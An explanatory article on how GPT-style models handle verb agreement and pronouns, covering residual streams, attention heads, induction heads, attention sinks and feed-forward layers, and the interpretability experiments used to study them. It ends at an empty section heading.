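# Attention heads, feed-forward layers and circuits: how GPT-style models handle verb agreement and pronouns, and how researchers find out

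## What a GPT-style model does when it predicts a word

A GPT-style language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It writes a whole answer by repeating this step, adding one word each time. Its predictions reflect grammar, including verb agreement and pronoun choice, though no programmer wrote rules for either. After "The keys to the cabinet", a good model gives "are" a higher probability than "is". After "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at", it tends to continue with "them" or "her", pronouns that fit people the sentence has already mentioned.

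The first sentence comes from *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016). Linzen and colleagues stopped sentences just before a verb and had a network predict whether the verb would be singular or plural. The last two words before the gap are "the cabinet", and anyone who saw only those would write "is". Looking back a few more words would be enough here, but not in every sentence, because any number of words can come between an English subject and its verb. In one of their examples, the subject is "The building on the far right that's quite old and run down", which puts ten words between "building" and "is".

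The second sentence, from *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (Dang, Nouwen and Poesio, 2026), ends in "he waved at", which doesn't indicate who was waved at. Dang and colleagues compare it with "When John saw Mary and her bike, he waved at", where "them" would be odd because people do not wave at bikes. Both versions end in the same words, yet the better pronoun differs, so the choice must depend on earlier words. The second sentence also has no single right answer, unlike the verb example. "Her" could refer to Mary or the sister, and "them" could refer to both, so the experiment measures preference rather than accuracy.

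### One input, from text to probabilities

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. If the vocabulary includes each word of the first sentence as a single token, the input is the five tokens "The", "keys", "to", "the" and "cabinet".

For each token, the model looks up a long list of numbers, a vector called the token's embedding. In the largest version of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, the list has 12,288 entries, according to Lee and Trott's *Large language models, explained with a minimum of math and jargon*. The embedding of "keys" is the same in every sentence, so it can hold only what is true of the word in general, which can include whether it is singular or plural. In the much smaller network that Linzen and colleagues built, the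 direction along which the word vectors varied most separated singular nouns from plural ones almost perfectly. That network had no access to the letters of a word, so it must have learned which nouns were plural from the words around them, not from the final "s".

From here on, each of the five positions has its own vector, and the model's layers change these vectors step by step. Attention layers alternate with feed-forward layers. An attention layer contains many attention heads, each of which copies information from earlier positions to the current one. A feed-forward layer transforms the vector at one position without looking at the others. Researchers number these layers in pairs, so that "layer 13" means one attention layer and the feed-forward layer after it. GPT-3 has 96 such pairs. If *x* is the vector at some position, one pair updates it like this:

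*x*′ = *x* + Attention(*x* and the vectors at earlier positions)

*x*″ = *x*′ + FeedForward(*x*′)

The plus signs are the most important part of these two lines. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, rather than replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) named the running total the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. What one layer adds stays available to every later layer unless one of them cancels it by adding the opposite.

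At the end, the model takes the vector at the last position, which started out as the embedding of "cabinet", and multiplies it by a table called the unembedding matrix. This yields one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total, so the probabilities are positive and sum to 1.

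The prediction of "are" uses only the last position, position five, but the plural subject is at position two. Feed-forward layers cannot move information between positions, so attention heads have to bring the subject's number to position five, in one step or several. Elhage and colleagues make the same point with a model that has no layers. It goes straight from embedding to unembedding, so it can use only the current token and can at best learn which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". For the cabinet sentence, it could use only how often "is" and "are" follow "cabinet", which does not depend on whether the subject is plural.

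### Why the sum is useful

Because every layer adds its output to the vector, the final vector is the sum of the original embedding and whatever each attention head and feed-forward layer added at that position. In GPT-3, which has 96 attention layers with 96 heads each, this sum has 9,313 parts (leaving aside some constant terms): 9,216 head outputs, 96 feed-forward outputs and one embedding. Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each part and then adding, so the logit of "are" splits into one contribution from each component, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) sets out. A researcher can then see which components raised the logit and which lowered it.

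This split has two limitations. Models also rescale the vector before each layer and before the unembedding, a step called layer normalisation, so the split is exact only if one treats the size of that rescaling as fixed. The more serious limitation is that the sum includes only direct contributions. An early head may add nothing that directly favours "are" and still be essential, because a later layer uses its output.

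The plain sum is also no longer universal. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, note that the rule "new vector equals old vector plus layer output" had kept its form for about a decade. They propose a design that keeps several parallel streams, typically four, and mixes them at every layer with learned weights. DeepSeek-AI (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4*, adopted this design for a series of large open models. A plain sum gives every layer's output the same weight, so each contribution counts for less as the total grows. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) of the Kimi team, in *Attention Residuals*, replace it with a weighted mix of earlier outputs in which the model sets the weights. Kimi K3 uses a version of this method. According to *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026), its 93 layers form eight blocks, and the deepest layers draw on at most nine vectors, most of them summaries of whole blocks.

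Most interpretability methods assume a single residual stream and do not carry over directly to models with several, as Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ablate and Rescue*. They trained a four-stream model with 781 million weights and adapted some of the methods to it. In one experiment, they set two streams to zero and then restored only one of them. For one pair with similar contents, restoring either stream brought back much of what the model had lost. For another such pair, one stream brought back clearly more than the other, so streams with similar contents are not always interchangeable. The grammatical experiments on Gemma 2B, GPT-2 and the Qwen3 models all concern the older design, with one stream and plain addition, and their findings may not hold unchanged for DeepSeek-V4.

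### Logit difference, minimal pairs and attractors

How strongly does a model prefer "are"? The probability of "are" is a poor measure. "The keys to the cabinet" could just as well continue with "were", "in" or "that", and every bit of probability these take leaves less for "are" without revealing anything about singular and plural. Researchers therefore compare the right token with one chosen wrong token and subtract:

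logit difference = logit("are") − logit("is")

Softmax exponentiates each word's logit and divides the result by the same total. The total cancels in the ratio of two probabilities, so the probability of "are" divided by that of "is" equals *e* raised to their logit difference. A difference of 0 means that the two words are equally likely. A difference of 3 means that "are" is about 20 times as likely as "is", however much probability goes to other words. Like a single logit, the logit difference can be split into contributions from each component of the model. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024) uses the logit difference between "has" and "have" to study agreement in Gemma 2B.

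A single sentence still does not isolate number, because "keys" differs from "cabinet" in many other ways, and any of them might affect the vectors. Researchers therefore use minimal pairs, two inputs that differ only in the property under test, such as "The keys to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinet". If the model has the rule, the logit difference should be positive for the first and negative for the second, and anything that changes inside the model between the two must come from the number of the subject. The two inputs should also line up token by token, so that position five in one corresponds to position five in the other. To meet this requirement, Dang and colleagues generated 300 beginnings of the "sister" kind and 300 of the "bike" kind, all of equal length, with a single token for each person or thing.

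The other noun matters too. Linzen and colleagues call a noun an attractor when it stands between subject and verb and differs from the subject in number. Two of the four versions of the cabinet sentence contain one:

| Text so far | Right verb | Verb that fits the nearest noun | Attractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key to the cabinet | is | is | none |
| The key to the cabinets | is | are | cabinets |
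| The keys to the cabinet | are | is | cabinet |
| The keys to the cabinets | are | are | none |

The term comes from research on people, who make the same mistake. When asked to continue "the key to the cabinets", speakers sometimes say "are". *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference* (2023) traces this effect to experiments by Bock and Miller in 1991.

An agreement test without attractors proves very little. Linzen and colleagues trained one network on the number-guessing task with full sentences from Wikipedia and another with only the nouns of each sentence, in order. The nouns-only network still got about 95% of cases right, because most sentences are easy and the verb often stands right beside its subject. But when the last noun before the verb was an attractor, it failed in 40 to 46% of cases, depending on which nouns it received, while the network trained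 on full sentences failed in about 6%. The overall score alone would have suggested that the nouns-only network had learned a good deal of syntax.

Those networks were LSTMs, an older design that processes a sentence one word at a time. GPT-style models are also sensitive to attractors. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021) reports that GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, prefers the right verb more strongly when the intervening noun has the same number as the subject. Adverbs in the same position have little effect, even when they add as many tokens, so distance is not the main difficulty. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) finds that attractors hurt language models more in some sentences than in others, and takes this as a possible sign that the models rely on narrower patterns or surface shortcuts instead of one general rule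 of agreement. That may well be right for some models, but test scores alone cannot confirm it, because a general rule with some interference can produce much the same errors as a set of good shortcuts.

### Every weight is readable, and the rules are still unknown

A model's weights are the numbers in its embedding table, attention heads, feed-forward layers and unembedding matrix. Anyone can download and print all the weights of an open model such as Gemma 2B.

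The weights are hard to interpret because of how they are learned. Training runs the model on a huge amount of text and, after each batch, adjusts the weights so that the token that actually came next gets a slightly higher probability. Nobody tells the model what a subject is, or that verbs agree with one. Training can settle on any arrangement of weights that predicts "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", however disorganized. The largest GPT-3 model has 175 billion weights, none of them labeled. Lee and Trott conclude that nobody fully understands the inner workings of such models, and the much larger models built since are no easier to understand.

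Even the individual numbers in the residual stream need not mean anything. Elhage and colleagues observe that one could rotate the whole vector space, adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and get a model that behaves exactly as before, although entry 4,071 of the vector, for example, would hold something quite different. If the residual stream represents "plural subject", it probably does so as a direction across many entries, which researchers have to find.

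It is fairly safe to say that a model must contain complicated mechanisms for grammar, but this doesn't explain how they work. Researchers have to find out by experiment which heads carry the information that "keys" is plural to the last position, what they write there, which later layers use it to raise the score for "are", and how the model's choice of verb changes when one of these parts is removed.

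The field of mechanistic interpretability attempts this by reverse-engineering a trained network, much as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program. Researchers pick a behaviour, look for the components that produce it, and try to describe what each one computes precisely enough that an experiment could prove the description wrong.

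## How an attention head works, alone and in combination

To predict "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", the model needs attention heads to bring the grammatical number of "keys" to the last position. At each position, a head computes a weighted average of information from that position and the earlier ones, and adds the result to the residual stream.

### The computation, step by step

A head multiplies the residual-stream vector *x* at every position by three learned matrices, *W*_Q, *W*_K and *W*_V. This gives each position a query, a key and a value, all much shorter than *x*. Elhage and colleagues give 64 and 128 entries as common lengths. The head uses queries and keys to compare positions, while the values hold the information it may copy.

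To update position *i*, the head compares the query there with the key at each position *j*:

score(*i*, *j*) = *q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*

The dot product multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is large when they point in similar directions. The number *d* is how many entries each vector has. Vectors with more entries tend to have larger dot products, and dividing by √*d* corrects for this. Without the division, softmax would often put nearly all the weight on a single token.

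The head computes scores only for positions up to and including *i*. This restriction, the causal mask, keeps the model from reading the words that it is learning to predict. Softmax then turns the scores into weights, just as it turns logits into probabilities at the end of the model:

weight(*i*, *j*) = *e*^score(*i*, *j*) / (sum of *e*^score(*i*, *m*) over all positions *m* ≤ *i*)

The weights are positive and sum to 1. Together they form the head's attention pattern, and researchers say that a head "attends to" a token when that token's weight is large. Finally, the head adds up the values in proportion to these weights, and an output matrix *W*_O turns the sum back into a vector of the same length as *x*:

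output(*i*) = *W*_O × (sum of weight(*i*, *j*) × *v*ⱼ over all positions *j* ≤ *i*)

Suppose a head attends from the last token of "The keys to the cabinet", and its value for each token is a single number: +1 for a plural noun, −1 for a singular noun and 0 for anything else. The scores below are invented.

| Token | Scaled score | *e* to that power | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
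| The | 0 | 1.0 | 0.015 | 0 | 0 |
| keys | 4 | 54.6 | 0.84 | +1 | +0.84 |
| to | 0 | 1.0 | 0.015 | 0 | 0 |
| the | 0 | 1.0 | 0.015 | 0 | 0 |
| cabinet | 2 | 7.4 | 0.11 | −1 | −0.11 |
| Sum | | 65.0 | 1 | | +0.73 |

The head writes +0.73 in the direction that represents "plural", and later layers can use this to raise the logit of "are". The result depends heavily on the gap between the two nouns' scores. If "cabinet" scored 3 instead of 2, the output would drop to +0.44. If both nouns scored 4, they would get equal weight, their values of +1 and −1 would cancel, and the head would contribute nothing to the choice of verb. An attractor can therefore cancel the subject's contribution even when no other token gets more weight than the subject.

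If the second noun were "cabinets", the two nouns' contributions would add up to +0.95 instead of partly cancelling. This is consistent with GPT-2's stronger preference for the right verb when the nouns are both singular or both plural, but many other mechanisms would produce the same difference.

### Where to look and what to copy

The weight column and the value column of the table come from separate parts of the head. Elhage and colleagues showed that the four matrices always act in pairs. Leaving out the division by √*d*, the score of position *j* is

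*x*ᵢᵀ (*W*_Qᵀ *W*_K) *x*ⱼ

and the vector that the head copies from position *j*, before weighting, is

(*W*_O *W*_V) *x*ⱼ

The product *W*_Qᵀ *W*_K is the basis of the query-key (QK) circuit, which determines where the head attends. The product *W*_O *W*_V is the basis of the output-value (OV) circuit, which determines what the head adds when it attends there. The invented head's QK circuit would be at fault if the head gave both nouns equal scores. Its OV circuit would be at fault if the head attended to "keys" but copied only the word's topic and not its number.

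Researchers can study the two circuits separately. They can run a model once, store all its attention patterns, and run it again with those patterns fixed. In an attention-only model without layer normalisation, fixing the patterns makes the logits a linear function of the input tokens, which is far easier to analyse than the full computation.

The separation also causes errors. Elhage and colleagues studied models with a single attention layer, where each head connects three tokens: the one it attends to, the current one and the one it makes more likely. A head that attends from "in" back to "keep" can raise the score of "mind", as in "keep in mind". The same head may attend from "at" back to "keep" and raise the score of "bay". But the OV circuit uses only "keep", so it raises both scores in both cases, which also makes the model more likely to write "keep in bay" and "keep at mind".

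Many heads in these small models copy, meaning that they mainly raise the logits of the tokens they attend to, or of similar ones. In one single-layer model, 10 of 12 heads did this. The test for copying multiplies the OV matrix by the embedding and unembedding matrices, which gives a table of how much attending to each token changes the logit of every token. If the table's eigenvalues are mostly positive, groups of tokens tend to raise their own logits. Such a group might be a word and its spelling variants, or all plural words.

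In slightly larger models, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copied a mixture of gender, plurality and tense from nearby words, which helped the model choose pronouns and conjugate verbs. They mention this only in passing and report no experiment. The observation suggests that agreement could rely on the same kind of copying, except that the head copies a property of the word rather than the word itself.

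### How a later head uses an earlier head's output

The invented head gave "keys" a higher score than "cabinet", but nothing in the two words themselves explains why. Both are nouns, and in "The cabinet for the keys" the scores would have to be the other way round. A head in the first layer would find this hard, because its keys contain little more than the identity and position of each token. A head in a later layer can use what earlier heads have added to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues distinguish three ways in which this can happen, here applied to the cabinet sentence:

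- **Through the keys (K-composition).** An earlier head attends from "cabinet" to "to" and adds the information that "cabinet" follows a preposition. The later head's keys include this information, which lowers the score of "cabinet".
- **Through the queries (Q-composition).** An earlier head adds to the last position the information that a main verb is due. The later head's query there includes it, so the head attends to subjects at the points where a verb is likely to follow.
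- **Through the values (V-composition).** An earlier head copies "plural" from "keys" to "to", and a later head copies it from "to" to the last position.

Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends, whereas V-composition changes what it copies. Two heads linked by V-composition behave like one combined head, whose attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns. Elhage and colleagues call this a virtual attention head. In the two-layer model they analysed, virtual heads had little effect on predictions, though they may matter more in larger models.

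The weights give some indication of which heads are connected. Elhage and colleagues measured how strongly an earlier head was linked to a later one by multiplying their matrices and taking the size of the product relative to the sizes of the two matrices. A software bug distorted their published diagram of these links, which they later corrected. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) argue that this measure gives too much importance to a few strong directions. Their alternative ignores strength and measures how much the directions one head can write to overlap with those another can read from. In a two-layer model, it identified the links from two previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one, to the model's main induction head. The older measure was noisier and clearly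 showed only one of the two links.

These measures require no input text, but they show only that one head could pass information to another. Finding out whether it does so in a given sentence requires experiments on that sentence.

### Induction heads

The best-known example of composition is the induction head, which completes a repeated pattern. If "A B" has occurred earlier in a text and "A" occurs again, the head raises the score of "B". For example, the text may have mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and now have reached "Mrs" again. It takes two heads in different layers to predict "Dursley" (strictly speaking, its first token):

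1. At the earlier "Dursley", a previous-token head attends to "Mrs" and adds the information that "the previous token was Mrs".
2. At the new "Mrs", the induction head forms a query that matches keys containing this information. The best match is the earlier "Dursley", so the head attends there.
3. The head's OV circuit copies "Dursley" and raises its logit.

The two heads are linked through the keys. The induction head attends to "Dursley" because of the word before it, which a single layer of ordinary attention cannot take into account. In *Circuits Updates* (2025), a collection of preliminary notes from the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic, Chris Olah describes the same steps in terms of features, which are directions in the model's vectors that represent recognisable properties. The previous-token head turns a feature for X into one for "the previous token was X". The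 induction head matches on that feature and turns the feature for the token it attends to into one that makes the model produce that token.

The first evidence, from 2021, came from small models without feed-forward layers. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in models with two attention layers but not in models with one. The heads still worked when the input was a random sequence of tokens repeated three times, so they had not merely learned which words often follow each other in English.

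Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) made a much broader claim in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They proposed that induction heads might account for most of in-context learning, which they defined as the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads further into a text. They measured it as the drop in error from the 50th token to the 500th. In models with more than one layer, this improvement rose abruptly from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of prediction error) after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. An improvement of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th, on a geometric average.

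Induction heads formed during the same period. The models became better at predicting repeated names but worse at predicting names that broke the pattern. The first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, for example, mentions "Mrs Dursley" twice before it first mentions "Mrs Potter", and the models predicted "Potter" less well after the change.

To test whether induction heads cause in-context learning or only develop at the same time, Olsson and colleagues also changed the models' design. They let each key mix information from the current token and the one before it, which makes a separate previous-token head unnecessary. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier than before. In another experiment, they removed individual heads from small models, a method called ablation. In the small models without feed-forward layers, nearly all in-context learning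 seemed to come from induction heads. They had no such ablations for their largest models, where the evidence was mostly correlational. They also raised the possibility that models learn to combine layers in general at this stage, and that induction heads are only one result.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) found that induction heads emerge more slowly when the training texts are longer. According to *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025), Yin and Steinhardt argued in 2025 that a different type of head is mainly responsible for few-shot learning, the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues used a different measure, prediction error across ordinary text, but induction heads in the strict sense now seem unlikely to explain most of what people mean by in-context learning in large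 models.

### Copying tokens and copying whole words

Token induction heads, the kind known from earlier work, copy one token at a time. They cannot easily translate, because a word and its translation may have different numbers of tokens. Feucht and colleagues found a second group of heads that copy whole words or names, which they call concept induction heads.

The researchers found these heads using words that span several tokens, such as "waxwing", which the model reads as "w", "ax" and "wing". The input was a random sequence followed by "waxwing", then the same random sequence followed by "w". In a second version, they replaced everything before the repetition with other random tokens, so the model had nothing to copy. Using a method called activation patching, they took the output of a single head from the intact version, at the position just before the final "w", and put it into the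 second version at the same position. If this made "ax" more likely after "w", the head had passed on information about more than the next token. When they repeated the test with random tokens instead of real words, even the largest effects were at most a third as strong, so the heads were not simply copying arbitrary strings.

Few heads ranked highly on both kinds of copying. The two groups also attended to different parts of a word. When "windowpane" was about to be repeated, token heads attended to the first piece of its earlier occurrence, "window", while concept heads attended to the last, "ane", by which point the model could have combined the pieces into one meaning. In Llama-2-7b, a model from Meta with 7 billion weights, some heads attended to both pieces, though.

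Feucht and colleagues then replaced the outputs of each group of heads with their averages over other texts. Without the concept heads, Llama-2-7b became worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms but could still copy nonsense. Without the token heads, it could no longer copy nonsense but could still translate. It copied lists of ordinary English words well in both cases, since either group is enough for that. When Llama-3-8b had to copy a piece of Python code without its main token heads, it turned a loop into a one-line expression with the same meaning. Two of the other three models behaved similarly to Llama-2-7b, but removing token heads from Pythia-6.9b had less clear effects.

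The concept heads seem to copy information that is largely independent of language. In one experiment, Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of 80 concept heads while the model was translating a word from Spanish into Italian, and inserted them while it was translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model tended to produce the Chinese translation of the Spanish word. This is fairly strong evidence that the heads carry the meaning of a word, because the inserted outputs changed the meaning of the model's answer but not its language.

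In experiments on grammar, a name split into three tokens may involve different heads from a one-token name. Dang and colleagues avoided this problem by using a single token for each person or thing, so their results may not apply to names split into several tokens.

Matching can be looser still. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for inspecting attention heads and describes a head in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 that helps with rhyming verse. At the end of "gleam", the head attended to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" had not occurred before. An ordinary induction head matches identical tokens, but this one matched the "ee" sound at the end of both lines. Only its QK circuit was unusual, since it then copied the line break as an ordinary induction head would.

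### Attention sinks

A head's attention weights must sum to 1 even when no earlier token is relevant. In that case, many heads put most of their weight on the first token, whatever it is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. It is often a special marker placed at the start of every text.

Suppose the input to the invented head begins with such a marker, with a score of 3 and a value of 0. If the five tokens after it all score 0, the marker receives 80% of the weight, and the head adds almost nothing. With the scores for "keys" and "cabinet" from the table, the marker's share drops to 24%, "keys" receives 64%, and the head writes about +0.55 towards "plural". The head attends mostly to the marker by default, and shifts most of its weight to other tokens when there is something to copy.

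Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues found a real head like this in Gemma 7B (*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, 2025). It attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and to the start marker otherwise. The marker has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest, so the head changes the residual stream very little except right after an apostrophe.

Sinks take up a large share of attention. In a typical prompt, Llama 3.1 405B puts almost 80% of its attention on the start marker. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) found that the share was about 56% across most layers of the smallest version of GPT-2. They measured attention only from tokens in the second half of each 40-token input, because a token near the beginning has few others to attend to.

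They also traced the cause. GPT-2 adds a fixed vector, called a bias, to each head's queries. It also adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding, and the first feed-forward layer turns the vector for position one into a signal with a few very large entries. Most heads' key matrices convert this signal into a key that points in a similar direction to the query bias, so the first position gets a high score whatever the current token is.

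Ran-Milo and colleagues tested this account by changing one part at a time. When they gave the first token the position vector of the second, its share of attention fell from 56% to under 2%. Deleting the token's embedding made almost no difference, so the attention it receives depends on its position rather than on which token it is. Without the query biases, the share was about 25%. Other models have sinks without such biases, so this mechanism cannot be universal.

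Barbero and colleagues propose that sinks are useful because a head that attends mostly to the sink mixes in very little information from other positions. Too much mixing over many layers could make the vectors too similar to tell apart. When they changed one word of Gemma 7B's input from "greatest" to "best", the effects spread much further through the model if they had removed the start marker. This supports the idea, but removing a marker the model was trained with may disturb it in other ways. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) mentions a competing view, in which the model stores information in the sink for later use.

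Sinks make raw attention patterns misleading. In a text without a start marker, a head might give 60% of its weight to the first "The" in "The keys to the cabinet" and copy almost nothing from it. Elhage and colleagues therefore multiply each weight by the length of the value vector at that position, which shows roughly how much the head moves from there. The corrected pattern still does not show what the head moves or whether the model uses it.

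### One head, several jobs

Researchers usually name a head after the job in which they found it, but it may do other things in other texts. With HeadVis, Luger and colleagues look at a head's behaviour across a broad collection of texts and trace which features account for a given attention weight. They examined a head in an early layer of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier work had described as measuring the width of lines, and found that it did three unrelated things:

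- It attends from a line break to the previous line break, which is the job already known.
- It connects the pieces of long words, attending for example from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".
- It connects the two tokens of a year, attending for example from "776" to "1" in "1776".

The head's queries, keys and outputs formed separate clusters for the three jobs. Luger and colleagues identified these jobs but still lacked a full description of what the head does. They expected the third job to cover all years from 1000 to 1999, but when they varied the year in a fixed sentence, attention was no longer strong for years after 1986. They do not explain why.

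One head can do several jobs because its queries and keys have dozens of dimensions, so different kinds of tokens can match in different ways. Its output has just as many dimensions, so later layers can distinguish output about years from output about line breaks. A single neuron in a feed-forward layer is more limited because it can only change how much of one fixed direction it adds.

A head that is active in several kinds of text may have only one job. Earlier work had found a head that picks the right answer in multiple-choice questions. Luger and colleagues saw it attend in a similar way when the model classified the sentiment of a text or continued a dialogue. In each case, the head attended to content that the model had already marked as relevant, and copied that content. Their best guess is that this is one general job, but they cannot yet describe it precisely enough to test this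 on every example.

Another head attended to items that did not belong. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, though one of the five was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country's name to the foreign city more than to any other city. Its behaviour on ordinary text was less clear. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, it attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a". An earlier head had attended from this "a" to the name of a Zambian organisation and had added features for Zambia at the "a". The later head used these features in its keys, a case of K-composition that could not be guessed from the words alone. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

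A head that carries the subject's number in a few hundred test sentences might do so as one of several separate jobs, or as part of a broader job such as copying properties of the main topic. Researchers cannot tell which from agreement sentences alone. One job may also be spread over several heads, though Luger and colleagues know of no confirmed example in a real language model.

### What newer attention designs change

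GPT-2 gives every head its own keys and values, adds position information to the token embeddings, and compares each token with all earlier ones. Newer models often change one or more of these features, and each change affects what researchers can learn from a head.

**Grouped-query attention** makes several heads share one set of keys and values, while each keeps its own queries. This reduces how much the model has to store as the text grows. As Singh (2026) notes in *Not All Attention Is Equal*, the softmax remains exact, so a researcher can still read off an attention pattern for each head. But the heads in a group are no longer fully separate, because changing the shared key for the word "keys" changes the scores in all of them. To isolate one head, a researcher has to intervene on its queries or outputs.

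With **rotary positions**, the model rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, instead of adding a position vector to the residual stream. The dot product of a query and a key then reflects the distance between the two tokens, which makes it easy for a head to attend to the previous token. But no single matrix describes the QK circuit, because the rotation between query and key differs for each distance. To measure how strongly a head matches a verb position with a subject, a researcher has to specify how far apart they are.

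**Sparse attention** selects some of the earlier tokens and computes exact weights only for those. If a head gives no weight to "keys", the cause may be the head's own scores or the selection step, which may have left the word out, so an explanation has to cover both. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that many heads still used the first token as a sink even when nothing forced the selection step to include it. The developers then added a learned sink that was not part of the text. It took over much of this weight in some heads, but others continued to use the first token, and the final design left the learned sink out.

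**Linear attention** departs furthest from the original. A linear layer keeps a fixed-size summary and updates it with each new token, instead of comparing that token with every earlier one. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* describes a design with three linear layers for each layer of full attention. The full-attention heads in this design also have a gate that lets them output nothing, so they have less need for a sink. The linear layers compute no softmax weights, so they have no ordinary attention pattern to show whether they took the subject's number from "keys" or from "cabinet". Researchers can still change "keys" to "key", or replace a layer's output with its output on the other sentence, and see how the scores for "is" and "are" change.

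## How feed-forward layers work

Once attention heads have brought the information that "keys" is plural to the last position, a feed-forward layer can use it to change the scores of "is" and "are". In the standard design, if the residual-stream vector has length *d*, an attention layer has about 4*d*² weights and the feed-forward layer paired with it has about 8*d*², or about two-thirds of the pair's total.

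### The standard layer

A feed-forward layer expands the vector *x* at one position, applies a nonlinear function *f* to each entry, and projects the result back to the original length. Leaving out constant terms, the formula is

FeedForward(*x*) = *W*_out *f*(*W*_in *x*)

The expanded vector is typically four times as long as *x*. In the smallest GPT-2, *W*_in turns 768 entries into 3,072. Applying *f* to each of these gives the activation of one neuron. The simplest choice of *f*, called ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. GPT-2 uses a smoother version called GELU.

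Without *f*, the two matrices would be equivalent to a single matrix, and the layer could only compute weighted sums. Applying *f* lets a neuron respond to a combination of conditions. For example, a neuron's input could be the sum of +1 if the subject is plural, +1 if a verb is due, and a constant −1. If *f* is ReLU, the neuron fires only when both conditions hold.

The function *f* also makes neurons a more natural unit of study than entries of the residual stream. Because *f* acts on each neuron separately, mixing the neurons before this step would change the output, so researchers cannot rotate them as they could the residual stream. Ferrando and colleagues explain that this makes individual neurons more likely to have a meaning of their own, though many respond to several unrelated things.

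The same formula can be written as a sum over neurons:

FeedForward(*x*) = sum of *f*(*k*ᵤ · *x*) × *v*ᵤ over all neurons *u*

The neuron's input weight vector, *k*ᵤ, determines when it fires, and its output weight vector, *v*ᵤ, determines what it adds to the residual stream.

### A neuron that favours "are"

A hypothetical neuron that responds to plural nouns can fire at "keys" in "The keys to the cabinet". But to raise the score of "are" directly, it must fire at the last position. The token there is "cabinet", which is singular, so the neuron can detect a plural only if attention has already copied information about "keys" to that position.

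The invented attention head wrote +0.73 towards "plural" at that position. If the neuron's input weights double this number, it fires at about 1.5. Suppose that each unit of activation raises the logit of "are" by 0.4 and lowers that of "is" by 0.3. Leaving out layer normalisation, the neuron then changes the logit difference by

1.5 × (0.4 − (−0.3)) = 1.05

This multiplies the odds of "are" relative to "is" by about 2.9. If "cabinet" attracted more attention and the head wrote only +0.44, the neuron would fire at about 0.9 and add about 0.6. If the subject were singular and the head wrote a negative number, ReLU would turn it into zero, so the neuron would contribute nothing and another component would have to favour "is". Researchers have found real neurons that contribute to agreement in Gemma 2B and in Pythia-1b, another small open model.

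### Gated layers

Most current models use a different formula, in which each neuron has two sets of input weights:

FeedForward(*x*) = *W*_down (*f*(*W*_gate *x*) ⊗ *W*_up *x*)

The symbol ⊗ means that the layer multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. Noam Shazeer compared several versions in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). In SwiGLU, *f*(*z*) is *z* times the sigmoid of *z*. The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. In GeGLU, *f* is GELU. According to *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026), the standard Qwen3 models use SwiGLU and Gemma uses GeGLU.

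A ReLU neuron can only add its output vector, but a neuron in a gated layer can also subtract it, because the second factor can be negative. If the gate of the invented neuron gives 1.5 and the other factor is +1, the neuron adds 1.05 to the logit difference, as before. If the other factor is −1, it subtracts 1.05, which favours "is". Researchers therefore need to know the sign of a gated neuron's activation to tell which words it promotes.

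The design caught on because it works better. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), which compared models with 223 million weights each, SwiGLU reduced the final prediction error from 1.865 to 1.806. It is much less clear why the design helps. Shazeer credited "divine benevolence", and *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) notes that the theoretical reasons remain poorly understood.

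### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

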